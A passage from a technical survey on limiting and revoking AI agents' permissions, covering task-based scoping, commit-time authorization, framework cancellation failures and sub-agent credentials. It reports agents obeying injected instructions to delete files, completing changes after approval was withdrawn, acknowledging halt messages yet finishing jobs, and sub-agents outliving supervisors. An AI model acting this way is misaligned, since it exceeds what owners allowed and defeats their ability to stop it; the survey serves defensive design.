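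People who set permissions by hand tend to grant too much. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

An agent's task usually arrives as text, so software could read it and choose permissions before work begins. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this with 600 task descriptions for a fictional company with six departments. Each came with a list of the permissions it required, out of 15 such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model as a classifier on 500 of the descriptions and tested it on the other 100.

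Noyan gave each permission one to three points based on how dangerous it was, so an agent holding all 15 had an exposure of 31 points. Limiting agents to the permissions of their department's role removed an average of 8.65 points, or 27.9%. When Noyan also limited them to what the classifier chose, the reduction rose to 26.15 points, or 84.4%.

| Limit on the agent | Exposure removed | Test tasks that lost a permission they needed |
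|---|---|---|
| Department role | 27.9% | 2 of 100 |
| Task classifier | 84.2% | 21 of 100 |
| Both | 84.4% | 23 of 100 |

The exposure figure should be read alongside the last column because it counts every permission removed, including those the task required. A system that granted no permissions would score 100%. Adding the role limit to the classifier slightly improved the score by removing permissions that two tasks needed.

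Still, most of the reduction was useful. After both limits, an average task kept 4.85 points of access, of which only about half a point was unnecessary. For a company that already limits its agents by role, the relevant result is that the classifier removed 78.3% of the 22.35 points that the roles left in place.

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that the classifier should block access in a real company only if fewer than 10% of tasks lost a needed permission and at least 90% of the permissions it granted were necessary. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, came closer to meeting the first, with 11% of tasks losing a needed permission. But it granted unnecessary permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small classifier at the same setting.

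A company handling 1,000 such tasks a day with both limits in place could expect about 230 of them to stop or ask for more access. Noyan's data are synthetic and the test set is small, so the real number could be quite different. Noyan also used only legitimate tasks. The classifier relies on the description it reads, so an attacker who can alter that description can make it grant too much. Surapani and colleagues warn about the same weakness in other systems that derive permissions from text. Choosing the permissions from the user's own request, before the agent opens any outside files or messages, would help.

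More capable models don't remove the difficulty either. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduced AuthBench, a set of 120 tasks in which a model reads an instruction and decides which files the agent should be able to read, change or run. Leading models often left out access that the job required and, in the same answer, allowed access to files it didn't need. Longer reasoning made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Splitting the decision into two steps worked better. The model first imagined doing the task and listed everything it might need, then questioned each entry. On sensitive tasks, this raised the success of overly strict models by up to 15.8%, and it made attacks less successful for every model tested.

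Some of these mistakes may come from vague instructions. A person who asks an agent to "pay the usual bills" hasn't said enough for any software to work out the exact permissions. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues describe a system that authorizes specific operations, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob, where OAuth would typically allow transfers in general. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, reports that PAuth could authorize all 100 test tasks without further questions when they were worded precisely. With the original wording, it authorized 71 and the user had to authorize the rest.

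Even a precise instruction may not determine which permissions to grant. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), a task can have several sets of permissions that are each sufficient and from which nothing can be removed. To find out when a colleague is free, for example, an agent might need access to either the calendar or the mailbox, and the mailbox reveals far more. Risk ratings don't always distinguish between such options. Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses where a service accepts requests) and one that reaches 355. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

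All these methods choose permissions at the start, but an agent often discovers what it needs later. A classifier could choose the starting permissions, and PORTICO's temporary grants could handle later requests. Somebody must still decide on requests that no rule covers, and leaving that to the agent seems unwise. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found that agents operating mobile phones systematically granted too many permissions when they answered pop-up requests themselves, even with no attacker involved. People also approve too much out of habit, so a system that ends grants early and asks a person to renew them could gradually return to broad access.

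### Does a narrower permission stop the damage?

Hagverdiyev's own experiment measured what happens after a malicious instruction misleads a model. For example, a model asked to summarize a report might decide to obey an instruction in the report to delete the file. Hagverdiyev recorded this kind of decision and submitted the resulting request unchanged with a broad credential and with three credentials limited to the task. Because the model's choice is the same each time, any difference in the outcome must come from the credential.

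The test used five small models running on a local computer and 128 scenarios involving simulated files, calendars, emails and payments. After reading the malicious text, the models made 2,054 requests that went beyond the user's task. The service carried out 1,649 of them with the broad credential, where the rest failed for unrelated reasons, and none with the limited credentials. The limited credentials didn't block any requests that the task permitted.

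As with PORTICO, the zero result follows from the design. Hagverdiyev supplied the correct permissions for every task, so the experiment avoided the problem that made Noyan's classifier fail in about a fifth of cases. The results for the broad credential are more informative. Between 8.9% and 37.8% of valid decisions after the malicious text led to a harmful action, depending on the model. Larger models may resist such text better, and the scenarios don't represent the mix of content that agents meet in normal use. But the experiment shows that withholding a permission can prevent the harmful action even when the text has misled the model.

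An agent might respond to a refusal by looking for a harmful way around it. Hagverdiyev gave each model one more decision after a refusal, and none of those decisions caused harm. Qwen3 4B always continued safely, meaning that it made a permitted request or called no tool, while Mistral 7B did so only about 54% of the time. An agent could continue safely by this measure without finishing the user's task.

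The credentials in this experiment differed in how much access they gave, not in when they ended, so the result supports RAII for permissions only indirectly. Once a grant has closed, the service should refuse any request that depends on it, just as it refused the deletion. If a malicious instruction in one task tried to use access left over from another, ending that access on time would have the same effect as never granting it.

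Narrowing a credential's scope can't prevent every misuse, however. In an earlier pilot, Hagverdiyev saw an agent make a legitimate payment twice. The credential allowed that payment but didn't limit how many times the agent could make it. A grant that closed when the payment service confirmed the first transfer would have stopped a later repeat.

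## CommitGate: approval withdrawn before the agent acts

PORTICO closes a grant after an event in the agent's work, such as a test passing. Sometimes access has to end sooner because the person who gave permission takes it back while the agent is still working. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro studies agents that act on an approval they read earlier, and proposes a monitor called CommitGate that checks permission when the agent makes a change.

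### The gap between checking and acting

The paper's main example is a deployment, which puts a new version of a program into service. An approval service records what the owner has allowed, and a separate deployment service holds the program. With invented times, the failure looks like this:

```
10:00:00  agent reads the approval               live
10:00:20  owner withdraws the approval
10:00:30  service checks the program's version   unchanged
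10:00:30  service deploys the program            success
```

The version check passes because the program hasn't changed. The deployment service doesn't check the approval, so the agent completes its task ten seconds after losing permission to do so.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program acts. Agents lengthen the gap between check and action because a model has to read one result before choosing its next step. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) found that 56 of 66 agent tasks contained a check that a later step relied on. With tools for the messaging service Slack, the average gap between two such steps was 1.7 seconds. Combining the steps into a single tool call cut it to 0.07 seconds.

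Web pages make the gap harder to close. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten browser agents in *Atomicity for Agents*, and all ten failed in at least one kind of case where the page changed before the agent acted. In one case, the user allowed a purchase at up to $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding. Browsers have no command that checks a page and acts on it in one step, so Jiang and colleagues added a final check just before the action. This shrinks the gap to about a tenth of a second but doesn't close it.

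Ordinary software has the same problem with approvals. Jenkins (2024), a project whose software automatically builds and tests programs, reported that one of its plugins let people rerun a job after someone had revoked approval of the job's script. The corrected version blocks such reruns.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 fixed flaws from the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments the user had never seen, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. OpenClaw, for instance, delivered queued actions without checking them against rules that had since become stricter, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-35648 Detail*, an entry in a US government database of software flaws. Thirteen of the 17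 flaws come from OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common such flaws are in other products.

### One complete, current justification

Santos-Grueiro's rule, commit-time authorization, allows a change only if at least one complete justification for it is valid when the service makes the change permanent. A justification can have five parts:

| Part | What it could mean for the deployment |
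|---|---|
| Grant | The owner's approval is still live |
| Premises | The program is the version the owner approved |
| Dependencies | Any required earlier step, such as a review, is finished |
| Binding | The request names the approved program, target and operation |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled the run that is making the request |

The grant and the binding are compulsory, and whoever writes the policy decides which other parts a change needs.

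All the parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose an owner gives approval 3 for a change to version 7 of a support ticket. Someone edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for the new version and then withdraws it, but never withdraws approval 3. A careless check could combine the live status of approval 3 with the version number from approval 4, and let the change through. Both facts are true, yet no live approval covers version 8. In logical notation, the difference is the order of two quantifiers:

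```
safe:    ∃ justification J  ∀ condition c :  J satisfies c
unsafe:  ∀ condition c  ∃ justification J :  J satisfies c
```

The safe version still allows for alternative approvals. If two managers have each approved the deployment and one changes their mind, the other's approval is enough.

The service must also check the justification and make the change in one indivisible step, for example inside a database transaction or while holding a lock. A withdrawal then takes effect either before the step, so the service refuses the change, or after it, when the change has already happened.

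CommitGate sits in front of the service. A trusted adapter, a small program written for each service, collects signed statements from the systems responsible for the facts, and CommitGate checks whether they contain a complete justification. If they do, it passes the request on, and the service checks again as it writes. The agent can carry a justification's reference number, but it can't issue the justification or alter its contents. A service that does all the checking itself is just as safe, so CommitGate mainly saves developers from writing the same logic for each service.

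Santos-Grueiro compared four methods on three small systems, with 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized changes per method. Without protection, the systems made all 12 unauthorized changes. A separate check of the resource shortly before the write allowed nine, including every case where the facts changed after that check. CommitGate and a service with the full check built in blocked all 12. Every method allowed the 12 authorized changes.

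*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested a similar mechanism on a larger set of requests. Checking only beforehand let through all 4,403 requests that became invalid after the check. Checking everything at the moment of the change blocked all of them and still allowed the 5,899 valid requests. As with PORTICO's handles, these perfect scores are mostly evidence that the software follows its own rule.

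### What agents do when their approval disappears

A final check would matter less if agents noticed withdrawn approvals themselves. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do by giving five models 18 tasks that each involved a lasting change to a local service. The instructions allowed the change only while the owner's approval was in force and the conditions under which the owner gave it still held. After the agent's first preparation step or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions.

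Each model attempted 36 such runs in each of three set-ups. In the first, the agent received no signal of the change in approval. In the second, the result of the preparation step included a notice of it. In the third, the agent had a tool to check the current status at any time. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorized change and nothing stopped it.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the model used the tool after the change |
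|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safety filter refused some of its requests, so its results come from a selected part of the tasks.

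The "no signal" column overstates the models' carelessness, because the agent could not have discovered the change in 22 of the 36 runs. In the other 14, its ordinary reading tools could have revealed the change, but Qwen, Gemma, GPT and Sonnet each still completed between 8 and 13 of those runs without authorization.

Notices worked very well for GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but Qwen often acted too early to benefit from them. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen had sent the write together with the preparation request, before any notice could arrive.

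Leaving agents to check for themselves was much less effective. GPT used the status tool in nearly every run, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet used it in only a third of its runs, and Qwen never did. An agent that has already read a valid approval has little reason to check it again. Even an agent that always checks can still act without approval, because the owner can withdraw it between the check and the write.

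In LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, a model can request a write and then wait for a person to approve it. LangChain runs the approved call without checking whether anything has changed since. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the owner changed something during that wait, and LangChain carried out all 28 resulting writes without valid authority. The model had no turn in which to ask or reconsider. With CommitGate's adapter, LangChain made none of these writes.

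In other experiments, agents were less obedient to a message sent during a task. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had agents run a harmless health check on a server and, partway through, told them to halt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never stopped in 40 runs. When the halt arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs with the same set-up.

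The age of the models explains only part of the difference from Santos-Grueiro's results. In another of Munirathinam's tests, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 stopped in at most 5 of 20 runs. The halt in that test appeared in a tool's output, where a model may treat it as data or a possible attack, whereas Santos-Grueiro's system prompt stated the authorization rule from the start. In Munirathinam's test, a harness that ended the agent's loop when it detected the halt succeeded in all 120 runs across six models, compared with 28 of 120 when the models had to stop on their own.

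Ordinary measures of success don't detect unauthorized changes. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made unauthorized changes in all 12 of their unprotected runs. The official scorer gave each run full credit because it checks only the final state of the shop's database.

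### Publishing code after losing approval

The coding tasks are closer to the bug-fix example. Each agent worked in OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents, and had to fix an old bug in the Python library Requests, run the tests and publish the result to production. A release service outside the agent's reach kept the approvals and the repository. On the unprotected path, the service checked only that the repository was in the expected state. On the protected path, the Git operation that published the code also checked that the approval was still current.

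When the owner silently withdrew approval, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 of their runs on the unprotected path. The code passed its tests every time, so nothing in it would have alerted a reviewer. The protected path published none of the revoked work and allowed all 12 publications in the runs where approval remained in place. Qwen and Gemma published something in only 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because they failed to finish the job, so their runs add little evidence.

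After the refusal, the three stronger models published to staging, a separate test environment, in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. Staging had its own approval, and the release instructions named it as the fallback. A refusal therefore doesn't have to waste the agent's work if somebody has planned an alternative. Results varied more without such a clear instruction. In the service study, 42 protected runs per model had a legitimate way to continue, and the number in which the model found it ranged from 9 (Qwen) to 30 (GPT).

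### When two services share the decision

The deployment service can lock its own records while it writes, but it can't stop the approval service from recording a withdrawal at the same instant. CommitGate handles this with a reservation, which is a lease for one exact change. The approval service checks that the approval is live, then issues a reservation that specifies the change, the resource version and an end time. The deployment service uses up the reservation in the same step as the write, so nobody can use it twice.

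Once issued, the reservation works until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the approval in the meantime. Suppose it lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the correct time. If the approval service's clock is fast by ε, it sets the end time ε too late. If the deployment service's clock is slow by ε, it recognises the end another ε late. The last possible use is therefore

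τ + 2ε

after issue. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, an owner who withdraws approval immediately after issue could see the change happen up to 1.002 seconds later.

That is far shorter than the five-minute tokens Artis proposes for agents. A reservation can be this short because the harness needs it only after the model has finished generating output and the request is ready. But if it's too short, valid changes fail. In a test with 16 workers changing different resources across two machines, 96.75% of the changes finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and all finished within 300 milliseconds. When the same number of workers shared one client process, almost none met the 100-millisecond limit, because the requests waited too long inside the client.

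When all 16 workers tried to change the same resource, only one succeeded each time, regardless of the reservation's length. The first write created a new version, and the other 15 failed because their reservations were for the old one. This is correct under the policy, but a team whose agents often edit the same file would see many refusals.

CommitGate adds little delay. Compared with a simpler program making the same checks, it added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check and less than a millisecond on average to the whole operation, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Most of that time went on issuing and using the reservation, which the simpler program also had to do. The whole operation is short compared with the seconds a model takes to choose its next action.

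A service could avoid the reservation's delay in honouring a withdrawal by checking, just before it uses a permit, whether the permit has been revoked. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a system that does this. It refuses a permit revoked after issue, whereas CommitGate would accept a reservation that had not expired. But the service that makes the change must have up-to-date revocation records, and those can fail to arrive.

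Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested that failure in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, using eight gateways, which are programs that pass agents' calls on to tools. Two intermediate servers received and stored a revocation, but the researchers blocked one of them from forwarding it to its four gateways. Those gateways continued to accept calls, and 112 of 225 calls changed files or database records after the revocation. That share depends on how the researchers divided the calls, so it isn't a typical failure rate. Both servers had reported success, which could mislead a harness, like Vault's message about AWS credentials. A reservation expires on its own, so it needs no such message.

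### What the final check depends on

CommitGate trusts the services that issue approvals and version numbers. If one of them signs a false statement or reuses an identifier, CommitGate can approve a change that nobody authorized. Santos-Grueiro proved the design safe with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the proof assumes these services are honest and covers a model of the system, not its Python code.

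The design also needs complete mediation, because CommitGate can't stop writes that bypass it, such as those from a job the agent started earlier that has its own connection.

The policy must list every fact that matters to the approval. Shu's mechanism stopped every invalid request in its own test but let through 25% of the 2,560 attacks in Zheng and Yang's test suite, while CONTINUITY let through none. Many of those attacks depended on facts that Shu's mechanism didn't track, such as where a piece of data came from. Zheng and Yang wrote the suite for CONTINUITY, their own system, which gives it an advantage. Listing too much is also a problem. In the LangChain tests, approval depended on the whole ticket, so an edit to a field the agent had never read led to several refusals.

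### Changes that outlast the permission

Even a perfect final check can't undo a change the agent has already made. If the owner withdraws approval a second after the deployment, the new program stays in service.

RAII has the same limit. In the C++ example with the `door` lock, a full disk makes the function return early, without updating the index. The guard releases the lock, but the entry already written stays in the file. Releasing a resource lets others use it again but does not undo what the program did while holding it.

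A C++ destructor can also reverse the work, and database libraries often use one to cancel an unfinished transaction. This works because the database keeps the changes provisional until the program commits them. Many of an agent's actions have no provisional stage. People may read an email as soon as the agent sends it, and other programs may download a library as soon as the agent publishes it.

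Reversing an action, where possible, is a new action that needs its own permission. An agent that has lost write access to production can't take down what it deployed there or repair a change it left half finished. The harness or a person should therefore hold separate access for cleanup, limited to restoring the earlier version.

Some systems hold back an agent's changes until the preceding work is complete. Santos-Grueiro tested one of them, Atomix, on ten trial publications. It waited for the earlier steps each time, but released six publications without a valid approval because its checks covered only the resource. With CommitGate and an approval check inside the final write, Atomix blocked those six and released the other four. Holding back a change gives the owner more time to withdraw approval, but this helps only if the service checks the approval before releasing the change.

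Information is even harder to take back. CommitGate can refuse to save a record in an outside service, but if the agent's request contained a customer's details, the service may already have received them. Preventing that requires a check before the request is sent, because revoking permission later can't undo the disclosure.

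## Six agent frameworks: work that continues after a task is cancelled

CommitGate can refuse a change after an owner withdraws approval, but it doesn't stop the program trying to make the change. RAII assumes the task's work has stopped by the time access ends. To stop that work, a harness often relies on an agent framework, a ready-made library for running models and their tools. Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks in *Stop Means Stop* and found that in all six, a tool could complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

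### What the tools did after cancellation

Khan wrote small test programs that did not use a language model, so any failure had to come from the framework rather than a model's choices. Each program ran a tool that added an entry to a log. The entry stood for an irreversible action, such as sending an email.

Khan set the criterion for failure before running the tests. A framework failed if the log entry appeared after the program that started the run had received notice of the cancellation. Khan applied the same criterion to missed deadlines in the timeout tests.

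The results depended on how the framework ran the tool. An ordinary Python function blocks its thread until it finishes, so frameworks often run it in a separate worker thread. An asynchronous function shares a thread with other work and lets that work run whenever it has to wait.

| Framework | Cancelled with a tool on a worker thread | Cancelled with an asynchronous tool | Deadline passed |
|---|---|---|---|
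| LangGraph (Python) | Tool still acted | Tool stopped | Tool still acted |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Tool still acted | No result | Passed the test |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Tool still acted | Tool stopped | Tool still acted |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tool still acted | Tool stopped | Asynchronous tool stopped; time limit refused for ordinary tools |
| CrewAI | Tool still acted | No result | Caller had to wait while the tool finished |
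| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Not applicable | Tool still acted | Tool still acted |

Khan got the same results in at least three separate environments. The OpenAI Agents SDK runs ordinary functions on worker threads by default, so a developer may not know which kind of tool an agent is using. Rewriting an asynchronous tool as an ordinary function could therefore break cancellation without causing an error.

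The frameworks differed more on deadlines. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late tool had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the action still happened. The OpenAI Agents SDK refused to create an ordinary tool with a time limit, so the developer at least learns about the problem before the agent runs.

For LangGraph in Python, Khan set a deadline on the whole run from outside the framework. Since version 1.2, LangGraph has also had time limits for individual steps. According to LangChain's *Fault tolerance*, LangGraph rejects such a limit on a step that isn't asynchronous, but developers can wrap blocking work in `asyncio.to_thread` to meet this requirement. The work then runs on a worker thread, which keeps running after the time limit passes and LangGraph stops waiting for it.

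If the developer has set a retry policy, LangChain by default reruns a timed-out step from the start. The old thread and the new attempt might then both send the email. LangChain advises developers to send the same identifier with every attempt so that the receiving service can ignore repeats.

Khan built the tests to provoke these failures, so they don't measure how often the failures happen in ordinary use. A search of the frameworks' public issue trackers found two direct reports of failed cancellation, one about LangGraph and one about LlamaIndex. The LlamaIndex user saw work run to completion after a timeout and after a cancellation, although LlamaIndex passed Khan's timeout test. Two reports are too few to estimate how often cancellation fails, and people who cancel a run may never find out that a tool acted later.

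### Why a framework can't just stop the tool

The same thing happens in plain Python without any agent framework. In this sketch, `push_fix` stands for a tool that changes the repository:

```python
log = []

def push_fix():                  # an ordinary function
    time.sleep(2)                # slow work
    log.append("pushed")         # the action

async def main():
    run = asyncio.create_task(asyncio.to_thread(push_fix))
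    await asyncio.sleep(1)
    run.cancel()                 # cancels the wait, not the thread
    await asyncio.sleep(2)
    print(log)                   # prints ['pushed']
```

Python has no mechanism for cancelling code that is running in a thread, according to *Working with threads*, part of the manual for the Python library AnyIO. Adding one could prevent a cancelled task from releasing its resources, which RAII depends on. In *What about interruptible threads*, a discussion on Python's forum, a contributor explains that a forced interruption can arrive while a program is already running its cleanup code, causing it to skip the rest of the cleanup.

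Asynchronous Python code is easier to stop because it pauses at known points. When someone cancels it, Python raises an exception where the function is waiting, and the function can clean up before it exits.

JavaScript represents unfinished asynchronous work as a promise, which other code can't interrupt. A program can send an abort signal, but the work stops early only if the function checks for it. LangChain's *TimeoutPolicy* explains that when a step in the JavaScript version of LangGraph ignores the signal, the framework discards the step's pending changes to the agent's saved state. This keeps the agent's records clean, but it doesn't undo outside actions such as sending an email.

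Khan considers late actions less serious than failures of approval, partly because only the action already under way can still finish. That holds for a tool that performs a single action. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on a system for running agents across clouds and devices, describes a test of tools designed to make 12 writes each. The researchers requested cancellation after the third write. Tools that checked for cancellation before each write stopped there, while tools that didn't check made all 12, including eight or nine after the system had responded to the cancellation. A tool that loops forever could keep acting until its program stops or its access ends.

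### Temporal and the need to report in

Khan ran the same kind of test on Temporal, a system that records the steps of a long workflow so that it can continue after a crash. In Temporal, an activity is a step that does outside work, such as contacting another service. An activity can send heartbeats, which are short messages reporting that it is still working.

In Khan's test, a blocking activity that sent no heartbeats completed its action after the caller had learned of the cancellation. When the same activity sent heartbeats, it received the cancellation and did nothing further. Temporal's *Activity Timeouts* documents this behaviour and warns that the software may hold back some heartbeats to reduce traffic, which delays delivery of a cancellation to the activity.

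In Khan's test, a deadline also failed to stop an activity that sent no heartbeats, which completed its action after Temporal had reported a timeout. Terminating the entire workflow doesn't stop such an activity either, according to a reply in the Temporal forum thread *Activities still running after workflow is terminated*, because it runs until its code returns.

For the bug-fixing agent, regular check-ins would make cancellation much more reliable, but the tool's code still has to stop when it is cancelled. Temporal's *Activity execution* says that an activity may catch the cancellation and continue. A developer might want this for a nearly finished step, but a tool running an attacker's code could also continue this way.

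### Stopping the work and revoking the access

The harness may not be able to stop a tool immediately, so it matters whether the harness revokes the agent's access before or after the work stops. A harness that follows structured concurrency waits for the work to stop, then revokes the token.

Suppose the bug fix needs matching changes in two repositories, and the developer cancels it just after a tool has made the first change.

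| If the tool | Revoke first | Wait first |
|---|---|---|
| Still has the second change to make | The change fails, and the repositories no longer match | The tool may make the change although the developer cancelled |
| Gets stuck | It has no access while it is stuck | Its access stays open |
| Tries to undo the first change | It can't | It can |

Undoing the change matters in practice because tools often clean up after themselves. An example in Temporal's *Long-Running Activity* catches the cancellation and releases the activity's resources before the activity ends. If the cleanup uses the task's token, it will fail if the token has already been revoked.

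Temporal lets the developer choose whether the workflow waits until the activity accepts the cancellation or proceeds without waiting. LangGraph offers a shutdown that waits for the current step to finish and saves the agent's state so that someone can resume the run later. This shutdown doesn't kill threads, and LangChain recommends adding a time limit for cases where the wait has to end.

That limit can be a short grace period for the agent's access, after which the harness revokes the token. If the grace period is 30 seconds and revocation takes up to another 30, the token stops working within a minute of the cancellation. The second repository may still end up without its change, but only if the tool can't finish or undo its work in 30 seconds.

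The right grace period depends on why the task is ending. After a normal finish, the harness can wait, since the remaining work is probably legitimate. If the developer cancelled the task because the agent seems to be following an attacker's instructions, the harness should revoke the token immediately and leave any repairs to someone else.

In GitHub Actions, a job marked `always()` keeps running when someone cancels the workflow, according to GitHub's *Workflow cancellation reference*. A developer could put the cleanup in such a job, separate from the cancelled work, and give it only the permissions it needs. Marking an ordinary job `always()` would be a mistake, because the job would keep running, and keep its access, after a cancellation meant to stop it.

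### A fence outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool does anything that affects the outside world, it sends SoundGate a request naming its run, and it proceeds only if SoundGate approves. After someone cancels a run, SoundGate rejects all later requests from it, which is called a fence. The thread or promise can continue computing, but it can't act on the result.

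Khan repeated the cancellation tests with SoundGate on all six frameworks, and SoundGate blocked the late action in each. It doesn't improve the framework's own behavior, though. In CrewAI, the caller still had to wait past the deadline for the tool to return, even though SoundGate had blocked the tool's action.

Revoking a credential also creates a fence, because the service then refuses the tool's later requests. SoundGate is more useful when the harness can't revoke a credential or when several tasks share one. If 100 agents use the same AWS role, SoundGate can refuse one agent's requests without interrupting the other 99. But it protects only against tools that check with it before acting, so a thief who has copied the credential can bypass it.

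Like PORTICO and CommitGate, SoundGate requires complete mediation. The Python code that makes a tool request permission takes 22 lines, but finding every tool that needs it is harder. If a developer misses one, that tool will keep acting after cancellation without anyone noticing.

Khan suggests using the operating system to block all network connections from the tools except those to SoundGate. A tool the developer forgot would then fail with an error. The block doesn't cover writes to shared files, which coding agents make often and which need separate restrictions.

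The harness also has to notify SoundGate when a run ends, including when a deadline ends it. If SoundGate is down, tools have to treat the missing response as a refusal, so an outage also stops legitimate work. Khan tested a version that saves cancellations to disk, and it still refused the cancelled runs after a crash and restart.

A small gap remains between SoundGate's answer and the tool's action, so a tool that already has permission goes ahead even if the developer cancels in between. CommitGate avoids this when the service checks permission in the same step as the write. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to narrow the gap. Its agents never hold the credentials for the devices they control. Instead, a gateway checks each action again just before carrying it out. The check uses a lock that a stop command must also take, so the two can't happen at the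 same time.

Even then, the stop command has to arrive. In the main tests of Airlock, which spread agents over several sites, 1% of commands to the busiest site took longer than about 2.3 seconds, and the gateway there could keep approving actions until the command reached it.

Like revocation, a fence can leave a change half finished. SoundGate checks each action separately, so it may allow the push to the first repository and block the push to the second if the cancellation comes between them. It would also block the cancelled run from undoing the first push, so the harness has to start the cleanup as a new run.

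## Heartbeat credentials and VERA: ending the access of sub-agents

Blocking the bug-fixing agent's run may not stop the sub-agent that runs its tests. The sub-agent may have its own run and credential, and both can stay active after the parent's access ends, depending on how the sub-agent got its access.

### Three ways to give a sub-agent access

The harness can let the sub-agent use the parent's credential, issue it a narrower child credential, or have it log in under its own identity.

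| Sub-agent's access | Effect of revoking the parent's credential | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's credential | Both agents lose access | Nobody can cut off one agent without the other |
| A narrower child credential | The sub-agent loses access only if the issuer or the service links the two | Many tokens have no such link |
| Its own login | None | Somebody has to end the sub-agent's access separately |

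Sharing the parent's access with a sub-agent takes the least work, and coding agents often come close to this by sharing the parent's tools. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a custom sub-agent in Claude Code gets all the parent's tools unless its configuration lists specific ones. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also has sub-agents share the parent's tools, and *EffGen* (2026), a paper on a framework for small models, makes this the default. If one of those tools holds a credential, the sub-agent can use the credential without seeing it.

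A harness can still narrow what a sub-agent does with shared access. For example, Claude Code's built-in Explore sub-agent can't edit files. But even with fewer tools, the sub-agent has no separate access for the harness to revoke when the sub-agent finishes. Shared access also makes the logs harder to interpret. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, point out that a log can contain every call and still not show which delegation each call belonged to.

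In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise organisations not to let agents share credentials. They recommend giving each agent its own identity, linked to a person accountable for that agent. A separate login suits the nightly check, but a child credential better suits a sub-agent that only runs the fix's tests.

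### What attenuation guarantees

Attenuation limits the child credential in two ways:

```
child's permissions  ⊆  parent's permissions
child's end time     ≤  parent's end time
```

Suppose the bug-fixing agent may read and write the repository until 11:00. It can give the sub-agent read access until 10:30, but not access to a second repository or access until 11:30.

*AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, enforces both limits with cryptography. An agent delegates by adding a block to its token, and verification fails if the block adds a permission, raises the budget or extends the expiry time. Each block must include a reason for the delegation, and by default a chain can contain at most three. *INTERSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists unlimited chains and the lack of cascading revocation among the causes of delegation abuse.

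The limit on end times doesn't help much when the parent finishes early. If the harness revokes the parent's token at 10:20, the child's token can still have ten minutes left without breaking the limit. *RFC 8693*, the OAuth standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for exchanging one token for another, allows this. It describes the exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the two tokens. An implementation may pass a revocation on to the new token, but the standard doesn't require it. The server can also issue a refresh token if the program needs access after the original credential stops working.

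AIP mostly leaves this gap open but keeps it small by giving short-lived sub-agents tokens that typically last minutes. It favors expiry over a revocation system. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the verifier instead checks every link from the child's token back to the root and refuses the request if any link has been revoked. In *xChk* (2026), deleting a parent agent revokes its descendants and their API keys. Vault's tree of parent and child tokens works similarly.

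Like any revocation, these work only if the news reaches the service that enforces the access.

### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

An orphan is a sub-agent that keeps running after its supervisor has stopped, perhaps without anyone noticing. Reid and colleagues treat orphans as one of the two main authorization failures in multi-agent systems that a single organisation controls.

A user can create this situation without meaning to. In the system that *Prime Agent* (2026) describes, a background program owns the sessions of agents and sub-agents, and they keep running when the user disconnects. This is useful for a long job, but a user who closes the window may assume the work has stopped. Vellum's *Subagent*, a guide to an AI assistant, explains that only the conversation that started a sub-agent can stop it. If that conversation has failed, stopping the sub-agent could be difficult.

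Reid and colleagues recommend that when a supervisor shuts down, it tell its sub-agents to shut down too. A supervisor that crashes can't send that message, so they also recommend a maximum lifespan for each agent and a cap on how many can run at once.

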